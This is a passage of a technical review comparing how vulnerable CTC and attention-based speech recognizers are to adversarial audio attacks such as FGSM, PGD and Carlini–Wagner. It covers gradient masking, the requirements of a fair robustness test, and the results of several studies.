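Extra steps sometimes help little because the gradients are poor. In gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though noise of the same size can still cause errors. Small gradients alone hardly hinder PGD, which uses only their signs. The attack fails when the signs are wrong, random or zero. This can happen if the system contains a step that can't be differentiated, adds random noise to its input, or has many layers that the gradient must pass through.

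A multi-step attack that does less harm than single-step FGSM may be poorly optimized. With a suitable step size, it can produce the same noise as FGSM, so a working optimizer should reach at least as high a loss. Żelasko and colleagues' comparison, described in the next section, includes a case in which PGD did less harm than FGSM. Error rates are weaker evidence of poor optimization than losses, because FGSM noise is usually louder at the same ε and a higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong words.

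Another sign of masking is that a stronger optimizer succeeds where PGD fails. Olivier and Raj suspect masking in attention models because these held up better than CTC models under PGD, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack could make a Transformer attention model output the chosen sentence every time. They suggest that adding a decoder to the encoder makes the model deeper, which obstructs the gradients. This explanation is plausible, but the two attacks differ in more than the optimizer. Their PGD attack is untargeted, with a fixed noise limit and 100 steps, while their Carlini–Wagner attack is targeted, adjusts the noise level and takes 50 times as many steps.

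A third sign is that the model's results keep getting worse as the number of steps grows, which shows that the attack had not converged. A flat curve doesn't prove that it had, because the gradients can also be useless. Prescott and colleagues, for example, passed the audio through a neural codec, a network that compresses sound by replacing each vector with the nearest entries in fixed tables. A tiny change in the sound usually doesn't change which entries are chosen, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

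The first attack on Whisper used PGD and ignored the codec. At ε = 0.001 and with one codec setting, it produced a WER of 10.5%. The second attack went through the same codec, treating its gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. It produced a WER of only 7.1%, even though it accounted for the defence and had five times the noise limit. The loss had hardly moved, which showed that the attack was weak. Small trial runs with different numbers of steps had not revealed this, because they all showed the same general trends. Replacing the codec's choice of table entries with a smooth weighted average during the attack raised both the loss and the error rates much further.

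### What a fair test needs

To compare two architectures fairly, researchers should run each attack until the loss levels off on both models, even if one needs many more steps. They should try several step sizes and random starts, because the loss can level off at a poor local maximum. They should also use several kinds of attack and keep the most harmful result for each recording. Random noise of the same size is a useful control. Prescott and colleagues found that uniform noise within ε = 0.02 raised Whisper's WER from 5.3% on clean speech to 6.1%, while PGD raised it to 95.5%.

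The attacker must also adapt the attack to the model. If a recognizer adds random noise to its input, a single gradient is unreliable, so the attacker should average several. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* averaged 16 gradients per step, which raised the WER of a defended recognizer at 35 dB from 29% to 34%.

The difference can be much larger. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defended recognizers by switching at random between one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. On German recordings, this made the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack miss its exact target in 41% to 51% of trials on CTC models. An adapted attack that minimized the average loss over all three formats reached the target every time. Its noise was only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder, and some of that may be because it ran for 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

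Recent studies meet some of these conditions. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tried three step sizes and five noise limits between 0.001 and 0.02 for PGD and momentum. It discarded settings that made the speech sound too poor and kept the most harmful of the rest. It then gave each iterative attack 50 steps, but the attacks needed different amounts of computation, because 50 steps of variance tuning with 20 neighbours need 1,050 gradients. Prescott and colleagues tested five limits from 0.0001 to 0.02 on recordings scaled to a peak of 1, so the loudest noise sample was between 80 and 34 dB below the loudest speech sample. They used 100 steps, but only one step size and one random start.

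Pizarro and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 4,000 steps on twelve English recognizers, covering CTC, Whisper and two other attention designs. When the number format stayed the same, the target WER was zero for ten of them, 0.4% for another and 10.4% for one version of Whisper. Because these success rates are so close to the maximum, a comparison has to rely on how loud the noise was, which depends on how much time the attack had to reduce it.

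## Comparisons between separately trained recognizers

In 2021, Żelasko and colleagues attacked a CTC recognizer and an attention model with the same method and found the CTC model much easier to disrupt. A 2024 study that compared four recognizers in this way ranked its CTC model in the middle for robustness, with attention models both above and below it. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because DeepSpeech 2, the CTC model in the 2021 study, was already behind the state of the art that year, and three of the four models in the 2024 study were trained on only 100 hours of speech. In each study, the recognizers also differed in much more than their training loss.

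### DeepSpeech 2 and an Espresso Transformer

Żelasko and colleagues compared DeepSpeech 2, which has convolutional and recurrent layers and outputs characters, with a Transformer attention model built in Espresso, an open-source speech toolkit. They trained both on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobook recordings, and attacked the first 100 recordings of its easier test set. They added the noise to the waveform, with the same maximum norm for both models. The table gives the WER against the true transcript.

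| ε | DeepSpeech 2, FGSM | Espresso, FGSM | DeepSpeech 2, PGD | Espresso, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10.9% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001 | 14.5% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 10.2% | 46.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 65.3% | 97.5% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 108.0% | 111.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 105.0% | 111.1% | 139.3% |

DeepSpeech 2 has a higher WER than Espresso in every comparison up to ε = 0.01. The gap is widest under PGD at ε = 0.01, where DeepSpeech 2 gets nearly every word wrong and Espresso gets fewer than one in four wrong. In the last two rows, the noise is louder than typical speech, and both models fail.

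The paper's text makes DeepSpeech 2 look worse than the table does. It describes the weakest PGD attack as breaking the model completely, but in the table the WER rises only from 10.9% to 15.2% at ε = 0.0001. The text also puts the relative increase in WER under the weakest FGSM attack at 50%, but it is 33% by the table's figures.

Some of the gap is unrelated to gradients. While testing a defence, Żelasko and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to unattacked recordings. This noise can serve as a control because it has the same energy as FGSM noise at ε = 0.01. It raised the WER to 20.9% for DeepSpeech 2 and 11.9% for Espresso. The models therefore already differ by 9 points with random noise, compared with 12.6 points under FGSM at this level. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* reports a similar difference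 for the same two architectures, with WERs of 27% and 12% in equally loud Gaussian noise.

General sensitivity to noise doesn't explain the difference between the models at ε = 0.001. Żelasko and colleagues found that random noise at that level had little effect on either model, yet FGSM added 23.7 points to the WER of DeepSpeech 2 and only 5.8 to that of Espresso. This is the study's best evidence that the CTC system was more sensitive to adversarial noise in particular.

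### Seven steps towards a random sentence

The attacks were weak, and possibly weaker against Espresso. PGD took seven steps of ε/5, totaling 1.4ε, while the attacks on Whisper described in the previous section took 50 or 100 steps totaling at least 2ε.

Both FGSM and PGD lowered the loss on a random sentence of about the right length instead of raising the loss on the true transcript. For an attention model, this widens the mismatch between teacher forcing and normal decoding, because the decoder practically never produces the prefix used to compute the loss. Only the loss term for the first token is sure to use the same prefix as the decoder. The CTC loss has no such prefix, and pushing a frame towards any wrong letter can damage the transcript. An attack on the true transcript might therefore have narrowed the gap, but nobody has tested this on these two models.

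Żelasko and colleagues also ran a stronger targeted attack, which is designed to shape the noise so that the speech masks it. It brought the target WER down to 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% for Espresso. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model to get a low target WER, so these similar figures don't show that the two are equally vulnerable. The noise limit started at 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and at 0.75 for Espresso, which is 37.5 dB higher and close to no limit. The attack lowers this limit as it proceeds, and the paper doesn't report the final loudness, though it mentions the high magnitude of the noise computed on Espresso. An attacker could thus force a chosen sentence on either recognizer, but probably needed louder noise for the attention model.

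### Retraining Espresso without label smoothing

In the main table, PGD harms Espresso less than FGSM does at ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Żelasko and colleagues suspected that label smoothing, a standard part of Espresso's training, was the cause.

Ordinary training pushes the decoder to give the correct token a probability of 1. To keep the model from becoming overconfident, label smoothing takes a little of that probability and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. The toolkit paper *Espresso* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a smoothing factor of 0.1 and 5,000 subword tokens for LibriSpeech, so the training target is 0.90002 for the correct token and 0.00002 for each of the others.

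Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without it and repeated the attacks.

| ε | Standard, FGSM | Standard, PGD | No smoothing, FGSM | No smoothing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.2% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 22.6% | 22.2% | 58.6% |
| 0.1 | 108.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 108.2% |

Without the smoothing, PGD harms Espresso more than FGSM does, reversing the earlier order. At ε = 0.01, the WER under PGD rose from 22.6% to 58.6%, so much of Espresso's apparent resistance to PGD came from how it was trained and not from its attention decoder. The WER under FGSM fell from 65.3% to 22.2%, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. Because an attacker can choose the more harmful attack, the architectures are better compared by their highest WER. This is 65.3% for Espresso with smoothing, 58.6% without it, and 97.5% for DeepSpeech 2. The gap between the architectures at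 this noise level is then 32 to 39 points, about half of the 75 points found when comparing DeepSpeech 2 with the smoothed Espresso under PGD alone.

Work on image classifiers had already shown that label smoothing can make a network look more robust under PGD than it is. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with heavy smoothing that still labelled 75% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, while an ordinarily trained network labelled none correctly. The smoothed classifier did better against 20 small steps than against 10 larger ones. An attack that restarted from well-chosen points reduced its accuracy to 0.15%, and PGD noise computed on an ordinary network reduced it to 8%. These two attacks show that harmful noise existed and that PGD from a nearby starting point had failed to find it.

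Fu and colleagues explain this by the margin between the correct logit and the others. Without smoothing, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but smoothing makes the loss lowest at a finite margin. Their smoothing factor of 0.9 with ten classes makes this ideal margin ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. For Espresso, with a factor of 0.1 and 5,000 tokens, it is ln(0.90002/0.00002), or about 10.7, which hardly restricts the model. In the image experiments, smoothing affected PGD markedly only at factors above 0.3. It also protected the image classifiers from FGSM but made Espresso more vulnerable to that attack. The explanation therefore may not apply to speech, even though the failure of PGD looks similar.

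The ablation involved a single retrained model, and two training runs with the same recipe could also differ. But another training change had a similarly large effect. When Żelasko and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training recordings, Espresso's WER under FGSM at ε = 0.01 fell from 65.3% to 25.4%, while DeepSpeech 2's fell only from 77.9% to 69.5%. The ablation and the added noise each changed Espresso's WER by roughly 40 points, more than three times the difference between the two recognizers with their standard recipes. Comparing one model per architecture can't separate effects of this size from the effect of the loss.

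### Four SpeechBrain models

*Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) tested whether training on noisy speech protects recognizers against attacks. Its comparison of architectures is a by-product of attacking four recognizers from the SpeechBrain toolkit. One was a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0. Two were attention models with convolutional and recurrent encoders, which differed in their subword vocabularies and language models. The last was a Transformer attention model.

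The models were trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, and the Carlini–Wagner attack was run for up to 3,000 steps on 300 recordings per model. An attack succeeds if the output matches the target sentence exactly. The loudness measure is segmental SNR, the average of the SNRs of short frames in decibels. The table gives the results for models trained without augmentation.

| Recognizer | Clean WER | Success | Steps to first success | Segmental SNR |
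|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent attention, 5,000 subwords | 8.2% | 88.3% | 454 | 9.3 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 3.1% | 100% | 155 | 18.5 dB |
| Recurrent attention, 1,000 subwords | 9.2% | 98.3% | 107 | 19.4 dB |
| Transformer attention | 9.9% | 100% | 19 | 28.9 dB |

The hardest and easiest models to attack both use attention. The recurrent model with 5,000 subwords was the hardest, while the attack on the Transformer succeeded after an average of 19 steps, with noise about 20 dB quieter. The CTC model fell between them, close to the other recurrent model. A comparison of CTC with only one attention model could therefore have found attention easier or harder to attack, depending on the model chosen.

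The two recurrent models both use attention and the same type of encoder, yet they are 10 dB apart, as large a gap as the one between CTC and the Transformer. Part of the gap between the recurrent models may arise because Pizzi and colleagues averaged over all 300 examples, including failed attacks. The attack lowers its noise limit only after a success, so the 11.7% of attacks that failed on the more resistant model probably contributed the loudest noise.

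Data augmentation changed the order of the models in the middle of the ranking, but not the top and bottom positions. When training included speed changes, the CTC model's segmental SNR dropped to 14.1 dB, compared with 18.8 dB for the recurrent model with 1,000 subwords. When training also included background noise and reverberation, the CTC model had the higher value, at 18.3 dB compared with 15.9 dB.

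### Later tests by the same group

The pattern recurs in two papers on defences by overlapping groups of researchers. In *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), the Carlini–Wagner attack produced a segmental SNR of 15 to 18 dB on recurrent attention models, 21 to 22 dB on wav2vec CTC models and 28 to 32 dB on Transformers. The languages differ, which makes the comparison less clear, but one CTC model and one Transformer both used Mandarin. The attack reached 22.2 dB on that CTC model and 31.9 dB on the Transformer.

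The same paper also reports results for untargeted PGD at one noise level, but they do not clearly rank the models. The WER was 90% and 102% for the two CTC models and between 95% and 126% for the attention models. Every transcript was wrong, so a lower noise level would have been more informative.

In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues attacked newer versions with much better and more similar clean accuracy. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, their 32-bit models had a WER of 2.0% for CTC, 2.8% for recurrent attention and 2.2% for the Transformer. The segmental SNRs were 18.5, 13.3 and 28.4 dB, in the same order as before. However, the 5.2 dB gap between CTC and the recurrent model shrank to 0.3 dB when both were trained in one of the 16-bit formats, but on German recordings the gap was 8 to 10 dB in all three formats.

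These attention models were also trained with a CTC loss, so their encoders learned from both losses. Strictly speaking, the comparison is between CTC alone and a mixture of CTC and attention.

### How the other differences could affect the results

The table lists some of the differences between the recognizers in the two main studies.

| Recognizer | Output units | Encoder | Training speech |
|---|---|---|---|
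| DeepSpeech 2 (CTC) | Characters | Convolutional and recurrent | 960 hours |
| Espresso (attention) | 5,000 subwords | Transformer | 960 hours |
| wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | 31 characters | Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 | 100 hours after pretraining |
| Recurrent (attention) | 5,000 or 1,000 subwords | Convolutional and recurrent | 100 hours |
| Transformer (attention) | 5,000 subwords | Transformer | 100 hours |

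Clean accuracy matters because a recognizer that makes many mistakes without an attack is likely to have more words that are close to being misrecognized. DeepSpeech 2 started with more than twice Espresso's WER. Subtracting the clean WER doesn't fully correct for this, and dividing by it instead can reverse the result. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, WER rises by 67 points for DeepSpeech 2 and 61 for Espresso, but this is a sevenfold increase for DeepSpeech 2 and an almost fifteenfold increase for Espresso. Clean accuracy seems to matter less in the targeted attacks. Pizzi and colleagues found no clear connection between clean WER and attack success, and the architectures ranked in the same order in 2026, when the clean WERs were nearly equal.

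Espresso is much larger than DeepSpeech 2, and Olivier and Raj suspect that extra depth obstructs the gradients an attack depends on. If so, Espresso would look more robust than it is under a seven-step PGD attack. This can't be a general rule about Transformers with decoders, though, since the one tested in 2024 was the easiest to attack.

The output units affect untargeted and targeted attacks differently. Suppose noise leaves each unit correct with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. A character model then gets a five-letter word right with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, while a subword model that writes the word as one token gets it right with a probability of 95%. The same error rate per unit produces a WER of 23% for the character model and 5% for the subword model, so DeepSpeech 2's character output could make it look weaker than its loss alone would. In a targeted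 attack, characters may help the defender, because the attacker has to get every letter of the sentence right. But the 2024 Transformer and the most resistant model both had 5,000 subwords, so vocabulary size alone doesn't determine the outcome either.

The encoder type could explain as much of the 2024 results as the loss does. Both recurrent attention models resisted attacks better than the Transformer. Self-attention may make it easier for an attacker to spread the noise needed for one token over the whole sentence. Nobody in these studies tested this by swapping the encoders while keeping the decoders the same.

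Pretraining probably helped the CTC model in 2024. Its encoder had learned from far more speech, some of it noisy, than the 100 hours available to the others. Background noise raised its WER by only 2.3 points, compared with 10 to 12 points for the attention models. If tolerance of ordinary noise also makes attacks harder, an attack on a CTC model trained from scratch might have needed less adversarial noise, bringing the result closer to the Transformer's. Pretraining could also have made the model easier to attack, because it doesn't train the features to resist attacks.

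Another difference is that all three attention models of 2024 used a language model and the CTC model didn't. A language model can stop the recognizer from outputting a sentence that the noise makes only slightly more likely than other transcriptions, but it can also make the attacker's sentence more likely if that sentence is fluent English.

### The same encoder design, trained separately

In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues at Google (2021) removed most of these differences by training a CTC model and an attention model with the same encoder design, 1,000 word pieces and LibriSpeech recordings. The CTC model had 8.9 million parameters and a clean WER of 3.6%, while the attention model had 10.3 million and 4.9%, so CTC was the more accurate design here.

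Their attack was unusual in that they trained a single four-second clip to work on any recording, rather than computing noise for each one, and did not try to keep it quiet. When the goal was an empty transcript, adding the clip to the speech succeeded on 99.4% of recordings with the attention model and 3.3% with the CTC model. When the goal was "thank you", the rates were 98.7% and 0%. The clip for the CTC model failed even though it was louder than the speech.

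When Lu and colleagues trained a clip to cause any error at all, the CTC model became the more vulnerable of the two. Its WER rose to 106.1%, while the attention model's rose to 76.0%. With almost everything else equal, which design was more vulnerable depended on the attacker's goal.

The attention weights explain the targeted result. In one plotted example, the decoder attended only to the beginning of the recording, where the clip was, wrote the target and output its end token. The CTC layer can't stop early, so the model goes on transcribing the frames that a four-second clip leaves untouched in a longer recording. Noise computed for a whole recording, as in FGSM or PGD, covers every frame and doesn't have this limitation.

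## Comparisons in which both recognizers share an encoder

Lu and colleagues gave their two recognizers the same encoder design but trained each separately, so the encoders had different weights. A hybrid CTC/attention model removes that difference because it has a single trained encoder, which an attacker can reach through either output. Olivier and Raj attacked recognizers this way in 2022, and Das and Chau did something close to it the same year. Both pairs found the attention decoder harder to attack than the CTC output, but their results leave some doubt about why.

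### What a shared encoder controls

Two outputs that share an encoder have learned from the same speech and use the same features. A given noise changes those features identically for both, so any difference in the transcripts must come from the layers after the encoder. Encoder type, pretraining and the amount of training speech could each have determined the results of the earlier comparisons, but here they are the same for both outputs. In both 2022 papers, the two outputs also choose from the same 5,000 subwords, so neither is disadvantaged by having to get every letter right.

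Even when the encoder is shared, a CTC output is usually one linear layer, while Das and Chau's decoder has six Transformer blocks, so comparing the two losses also means comparing a shallow output with a deep one. A hybrid's encoder is trained with both losses, so its CTC output may not behave like a recognizer trained with CTC alone. The decoder also tends to be more accurate than the CTC output on clean speech.

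An attack with identical settings can still weight the two losses differently. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, the same weight c pushes much harder towards the target if a program sums the loss over the sentence than if it averages the loss over the tokens. Olivier and Raj kept each attack's settings the same for every model, but c may not have had the same effect on both losses.

### Two encoders, each attacked through two outputs

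Olivier and Raj took two attention models from SpeechBrain, one built from Transformers and the other from recurrent LSTM networks. Both were trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, with a CTC loss on the encoder's output in addition to the attention loss. Olivier and Raj made two CTC recognizers by removing the decoders and reading the text from the encoders' CTC outputs. They attacked the attention models using only the cross-entropy loss and used no external language model.

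The Carlini–Wagner attack used up to 5,000 steps on each of 100 test recordings to make the recognizer output whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true one. A higher SNR means the attack needed less noise.

| Encoder and output | Clean WER | Success | Target WER | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 66% | 17.0% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 4.6% | 23 dB |
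| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |

With the LSTM encoder, the attack failed on 34 recordings through the decoder and on 9 through the CTC output, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With the Transformer encoder, it succeeded every time through both. The only difference was that the noise for the decoder was 3 dB stronger, or about 1.4 times the amplitude.

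The 9 dB gap on the LSTM encoder is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the averages include failed attacks. If they do, the failures may have contributed very loud noise, as they probably did in the averages of Pizzi and colleagues. For example, if the noise averaged 26 dB in successful attacks through either output and stayed at −10 dB in failed ones, the overall averages would be about 14 and 23 dB, as in the table. The gap would then come entirely from the difference in success rates, not from a difference in how loud the noise had to be for an attack to succeed.

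The encoder mattered more than the output type. Replacing the LSTM encoder with the Transformer raised the SNR by 17 dB for CTC and by 23 dB for attention. The paper concludes that encoder-decoder models are harder to attack than encoder-only ones, which is correct within each pair but not across encoders. Attacks on three wav2vec 2.0 models with CTC outputs, tested the same way, needed an SNR of 32 to 35 dB, which is slightly louder noise than the 37 dB for the Transformer with an attention decoder.

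The untargeted PGD attack took 100 steps and was run on all of LibriSpeech's easier test set at several noise levels. When WER was plotted against SNR, the attention models had lower WERs than the CTC models, so the attention decoder was again the more robust output. Transformer encoders withstood PGD better than LSTM encoders, although they had been far more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

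The models ranked in the same order under a maximum-norm limit and an L2 limit, except for the Transformer's CTC output, which was relatively more resistant to maximum-norm noise than to L2 noise. Peaked outputs could explain this, since they should help an L2 attack more than a maximum-norm attack. But the LSTM's CTC output didn't show the same pattern, and nobody measured how peaked either output was.

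### Testing the depth explanation

Olivier and Raj suspect that the decoder's depth masks the gradients. If depth only makes the optimization harder, the Carlini–Wagner attack should close most of the gap between the two outputs, since they consider it especially good at overcoming such obstacles. The 3 dB gap on the Transformer encoder is consistent with this. On the LSTM encoder, however, the Carlini–Wagner attack still failed almost four times as often through the decoder as through the other output. Depth can explain both results only if the LSTM decoder obstructs even this attack and the Transformer decoder does not.

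Depth should also explain the difference between the encoders, but it does so only in part. In an LSTM, information passes from frame to frame, so a gradient may travel through hundreds of steps in a ten-second recording. If these steps count as depth, the LSTM is the deeper network, which would explain its resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner blamed recurrent steps for the failure of their single-step attack. But the LSTM should then also have resisted PGD better than the Transformer, and it did worse. Olivier and Raj do not resolve this contradiction.

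A model protected only by misleading gradients should lose its advantage against an attack that doesn't use gradients. Their paper includes such an attack, though they don't apply the results to this question. The attack is a genetic algorithm that maintains a population of candidate noises and favours those that most increase the loss on the true transcript. They ran it for 2,000 rounds on 100 recordings, with noise at an average of 20 dB.

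| Encoder and output | Clean WER | WER under genetic attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 points |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 24.3% | 18.1 points |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 21.6% | 17.5 points |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 20.6% | 14.8 points |

Under the genetic attack, the attention decoder's advantage disappears on both encoders, and the attention models do slightly worse than the CTC models. This would be expected if gradient masking had caused the advantage. The evidence is weak, however, because a one-point difference on 100 recordings could be chance, and the genetic attack finds only mildly harmful noise, so its results are a poor guide to how the models would handle the worst noise possible.

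An attacker can also compute the noise using gradients from the CTC output instead of the attention decoder. On the LSTM encoder, PGD noise computed this way at 25 dB gave the attention decoder a WER of 121%. Noise that disrupts the decoder therefore exists at that level, even if an attack through the decoder doesn't produce it.

Pizzi and colleagues later used Olivier and Raj's code and got results that count against depth as a general explanation. Their Transformer attention model was the easiest to attack, and depth can't explain the 10 dB difference between their two recurrent attention models either. Masking probably accounts for some of the decoder's advantage under PGD. The difference in success rates on the LSTM encoder needs another explanation, or at least a test with a longer attack.

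### A Conformer with two outputs

Das and Chau fine-tuned a publicly available hybrid Conformer, a Transformer variant that adds convolutions to self-attention, with 12 encoder blocks. They used about 260,000 English recordings of speakers with US and Indian accents from Common Voice, a collection of speech from volunteers. They repeated the fine-tuning with different weights λ for the CTC loss, where λ = 0 means only the decoder's loss counts and λ = 1 means only the CTC loss does.

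The CTC-only and decoder-only recognizers started with the same encoder, but separate fine-tuning runs then changed it, so their encoder weights differ. They are still more closely matched than two unrelated systems. On clean speech, the CTC-only model had a WER of 20.9% and the decoder-only model 16.6%.

The researchers ran targeted PGD on about 1,000 test recordings, with an L2 limit of ε = 2.0 and a step size of 0.05. They took the targets from a generator of lorem ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text, so that the targets would share few words with the true transcripts. For each recording, they chose the target closest in length to the true transcript.

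An L2 limit of 2.0 allows loud noise. If the audio runs from −1 to 1 and the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the SNR can fall to 17 dB for a five-second recording and 20 dB for a ten-second one. A fixed L2 limit also allows more noise per second in short recordings than in long ones, unlike the limits that Olivier and Raj derived from an SNR.

In each case, the attacker minimized the same combination of losses that the recognizer used for decoding. The table gives the target WER, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

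| λ in training | Decoding | 500 steps | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decoder | 93.4% | 72.3% | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| 1 | CTC | 37.5% | 15.2% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | Joint | 59.9% | 35.2% | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.5 | Joint | 61.6% | 37.5% | 26.1% | 20.4% |
| 0.7 | Joint | 76.6% | 53.9% | 42.4% | 37.0% |
| 0.3 | Decoder | 96.8% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | Decoder | 100.0% | 81.3% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
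| 0.7 | Decoder | 97.1% | 82.5% | 69.6% | 60.6% |

After 2,000 steps, the attack on the CTC-only model had almost reached its targets, while the decoder-only model still got half of the target words wrong. The attack on the decoder-only model had made less progress by then than the attack on the CTC-only model had made in 500 steps.

Only the last six rows allow a comparison on identical weights. In each of the three hybrids, using the CTC output as well as the decoder made the attack much more successful. At 2,000 steps, the target WER was lower by 41 points for λ = 0.3, 43 for λ = 0.5 and 24 for λ = 0.7. The researchers never decoded these hybrids with the CTC output alone, so even these rows don't allow a direct comparison of the two outputs.

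Kürzinger found the reverse for the hybrids he trained, where joint decoding lowered WER under attack. He generated the adversarial noise from the attention loss alone. A second output can help against an attacker who ignores it, but the attacker in Das and Chau's experiment used both outputs.

### Training with CTC and then dropping it

When Das and Chau decoded with the attention decoder alone, the hybrids became the most resistant models in the table. The hybrids' target WER at 2,000 steps was 60% to 63%, compared with 50% for the model fine-tuned without a CTC loss, and it was higher at every other number of steps too. The weakness therefore seems to come from using the CTC output in decoding, not from the CTC loss's effect on the encoder.

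Das and Chau expected training on several tasks to produce features that are harder to attack. To test this, they added a third output, which distinguishes the two accents by averaging the encoder's vectors over the recording and passing the result through five fully connected layers. Training on all three tasks and decoding without CTC gave the best (highest) target WER in the paper, 67.0% at 2,000 steps. This is 17 points above the decoder-only model and 60 above the CTC-only model.

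Without CTC loss, the accent task had a less regular effect. Depending on the task's weight, the decoder's target WER at 2,000 steps ranged from 47.3% to 57.8%, compared with 49.8% without the task. Changing this weight alone could move the result by about ten points, roughly as much as the benefit of training with CTC. That benefit is more credible because it appeared in all three hybrids, but the paper has no repeated runs to show how much models trained with the same settings differ. The 43-point gap between the CTC-only and decoder-only models is much larger than the ten-point variation from the accent task's weight.

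### An attack that was still improving

The decoder-only model's target WER fell by 21 points between 500 and 1,000 steps, by 15 in the next 500 and by 8 in the last 500. It was still falling when the attack stopped, so 49.8% is an upper limit on what a longer attack would leave. The CTC-only model's target WER fell by 22, 6 and 2 points over the same intervals and had nearly levelled off. Stopping both attacks at 2,000 steps therefore makes the decoder-only model look more robust by comparison. The same is true of the hybrids without their CTC output, whose target WERs were still falling by 5 to 9 points in the last 500 steps.

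More steps might not have removed the gap. If the decline had kept halving with each further 500 steps, the decoder-only model would have levelled off at about 42%, still far above CTC. This rough extrapolation applies only to this version of PGD. The steps were large enough for the attack to reach ε, since 500 steps of 0.05 add up to more than twelve times that distance.

A different optimizer might have done much better than PGD. Olivier and Raj's Carlini–Wagner attack reached every target on a Transformer attention model with noise at 37 dB, about a tenth of the amplitude that Das and Chau allowed for a five-second recording. The two studies used different models, recordings and target sentences, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that PGD missed noise that would have worked against the Conformer's decoder. Żelasko and colleagues had already found that PGD understated an attention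 model's vulnerability.

The pseudo-Latin targets may also have made the attention decoder look more robust. An attention decoder learns which words tend to follow one another, and lorem ipsum matches few of the patterns it learned from English. A CTC output layer does not condition on its earlier outputs, so an attacker can more easily force an improbable sequence of words. Repeating the attack with ordinary English targets would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of targets.

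### Peaked outputs as an explanation

Das and Chau attribute the weakness of the CTC output to its peaks, which they suggest let an attacker produce overconfident scores. Such scores could determine the result of joint decoding because the recognizer adds log-probabilities, which have no lower limit, so a confident enough output can override the other even if its weight is small.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and, with the noise added, the CTC output gives the attacker's sentence a probability of 0.99 and the true sentence 10⁻¹⁰, while the decoder gives them 0.0001 and 0.9. The attacker's sentence then scores 0.3·(−0.01) + 0.7·(−9.21) = −6.45, and the true sentence scores 0.3·(−23.03) + 0.7·(−0.11) = −6.98. The recognizer therefore outputs the attacker's sentence, although its decoder probability is 9,000 times lower than the true sentence's. If the CTC probability of the true sentence had been 10⁻⁵,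 that sentence would have scored −3.53 and the attack would have failed.

The hybrids' results partly fit this account. The attack did better at λ = 0.3 than at λ = 0.7, although the CTC output had less influence on the transcript at 0.3. Das and Chau take this to mean that even a lightly trained CTC output can override the decoder. But the attack was most successful at λ = 1. Peaks alone don't predict that pattern, and the researchers didn't measure how peaked their models were.

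Another possibility is that the CTC loss helps the optimizer. Its gradient reaches the encoder without passing through the decoder's six blocks, so noise computed from the mixed loss may improve faster and eventually push the decoder towards the target too. In that case, the decoder alone should also output the target when given this noise, whereas under the voting account it should still score the true sentence higher. Das and Chau don't report this test. Olivier and Raj found that targeted noise computed through CTC hardly moved the decoder on the same encoder towards the target. This fits the voting account better, though that noise was computed without using the decoder.

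Voting can't explain why the CTC-only model was so vulnerable, because that model has only one output. Peaks could explain it only if they made the CTC output itself easier to change, which is uncertain because they add confidence as well as removing redundancy. Das and Chau proposed training CTC to be less peaked as future work, and attacking such a model with the same settings would directly test whether peaks are the cause.

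*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) suggests that an attention decoder can use the surrounding words to override a stretch of corrupted sound, an explanation that involves neither peaks nor depth. The idea comes from a comparison of Whisper with CTC models, but the models also differed in training data and input features, so the decoder's role in that case is uncertain. Under this explanation, unlike masking, some of the decoder's advantage should remain even against a perfect optimizer, and the advantage should be greatest for improbable target sentences such as lorem ipsum.

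### Chosen sentences and arbitrary errors

In both 2022 papers, targeted attacks needed more noise, more steps or both to force a chosen sentence from the attention decoder than from the CTC output. This held across LSTM, Transformer and Conformer encoders and two kinds of attack. The difference was 3 dB on one encoder and 43 points of target WER on another, so the papers are much better evidence that the attention decoder is harder to target than of how much harder it is.

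Lu and colleagues found the opposite order with their four-second clip, whereas the noise in the 2022 experiments covered the whole recording. A claim that one architecture is harder to attack must therefore specify both where the attacker can add noise and what the attacker wants.
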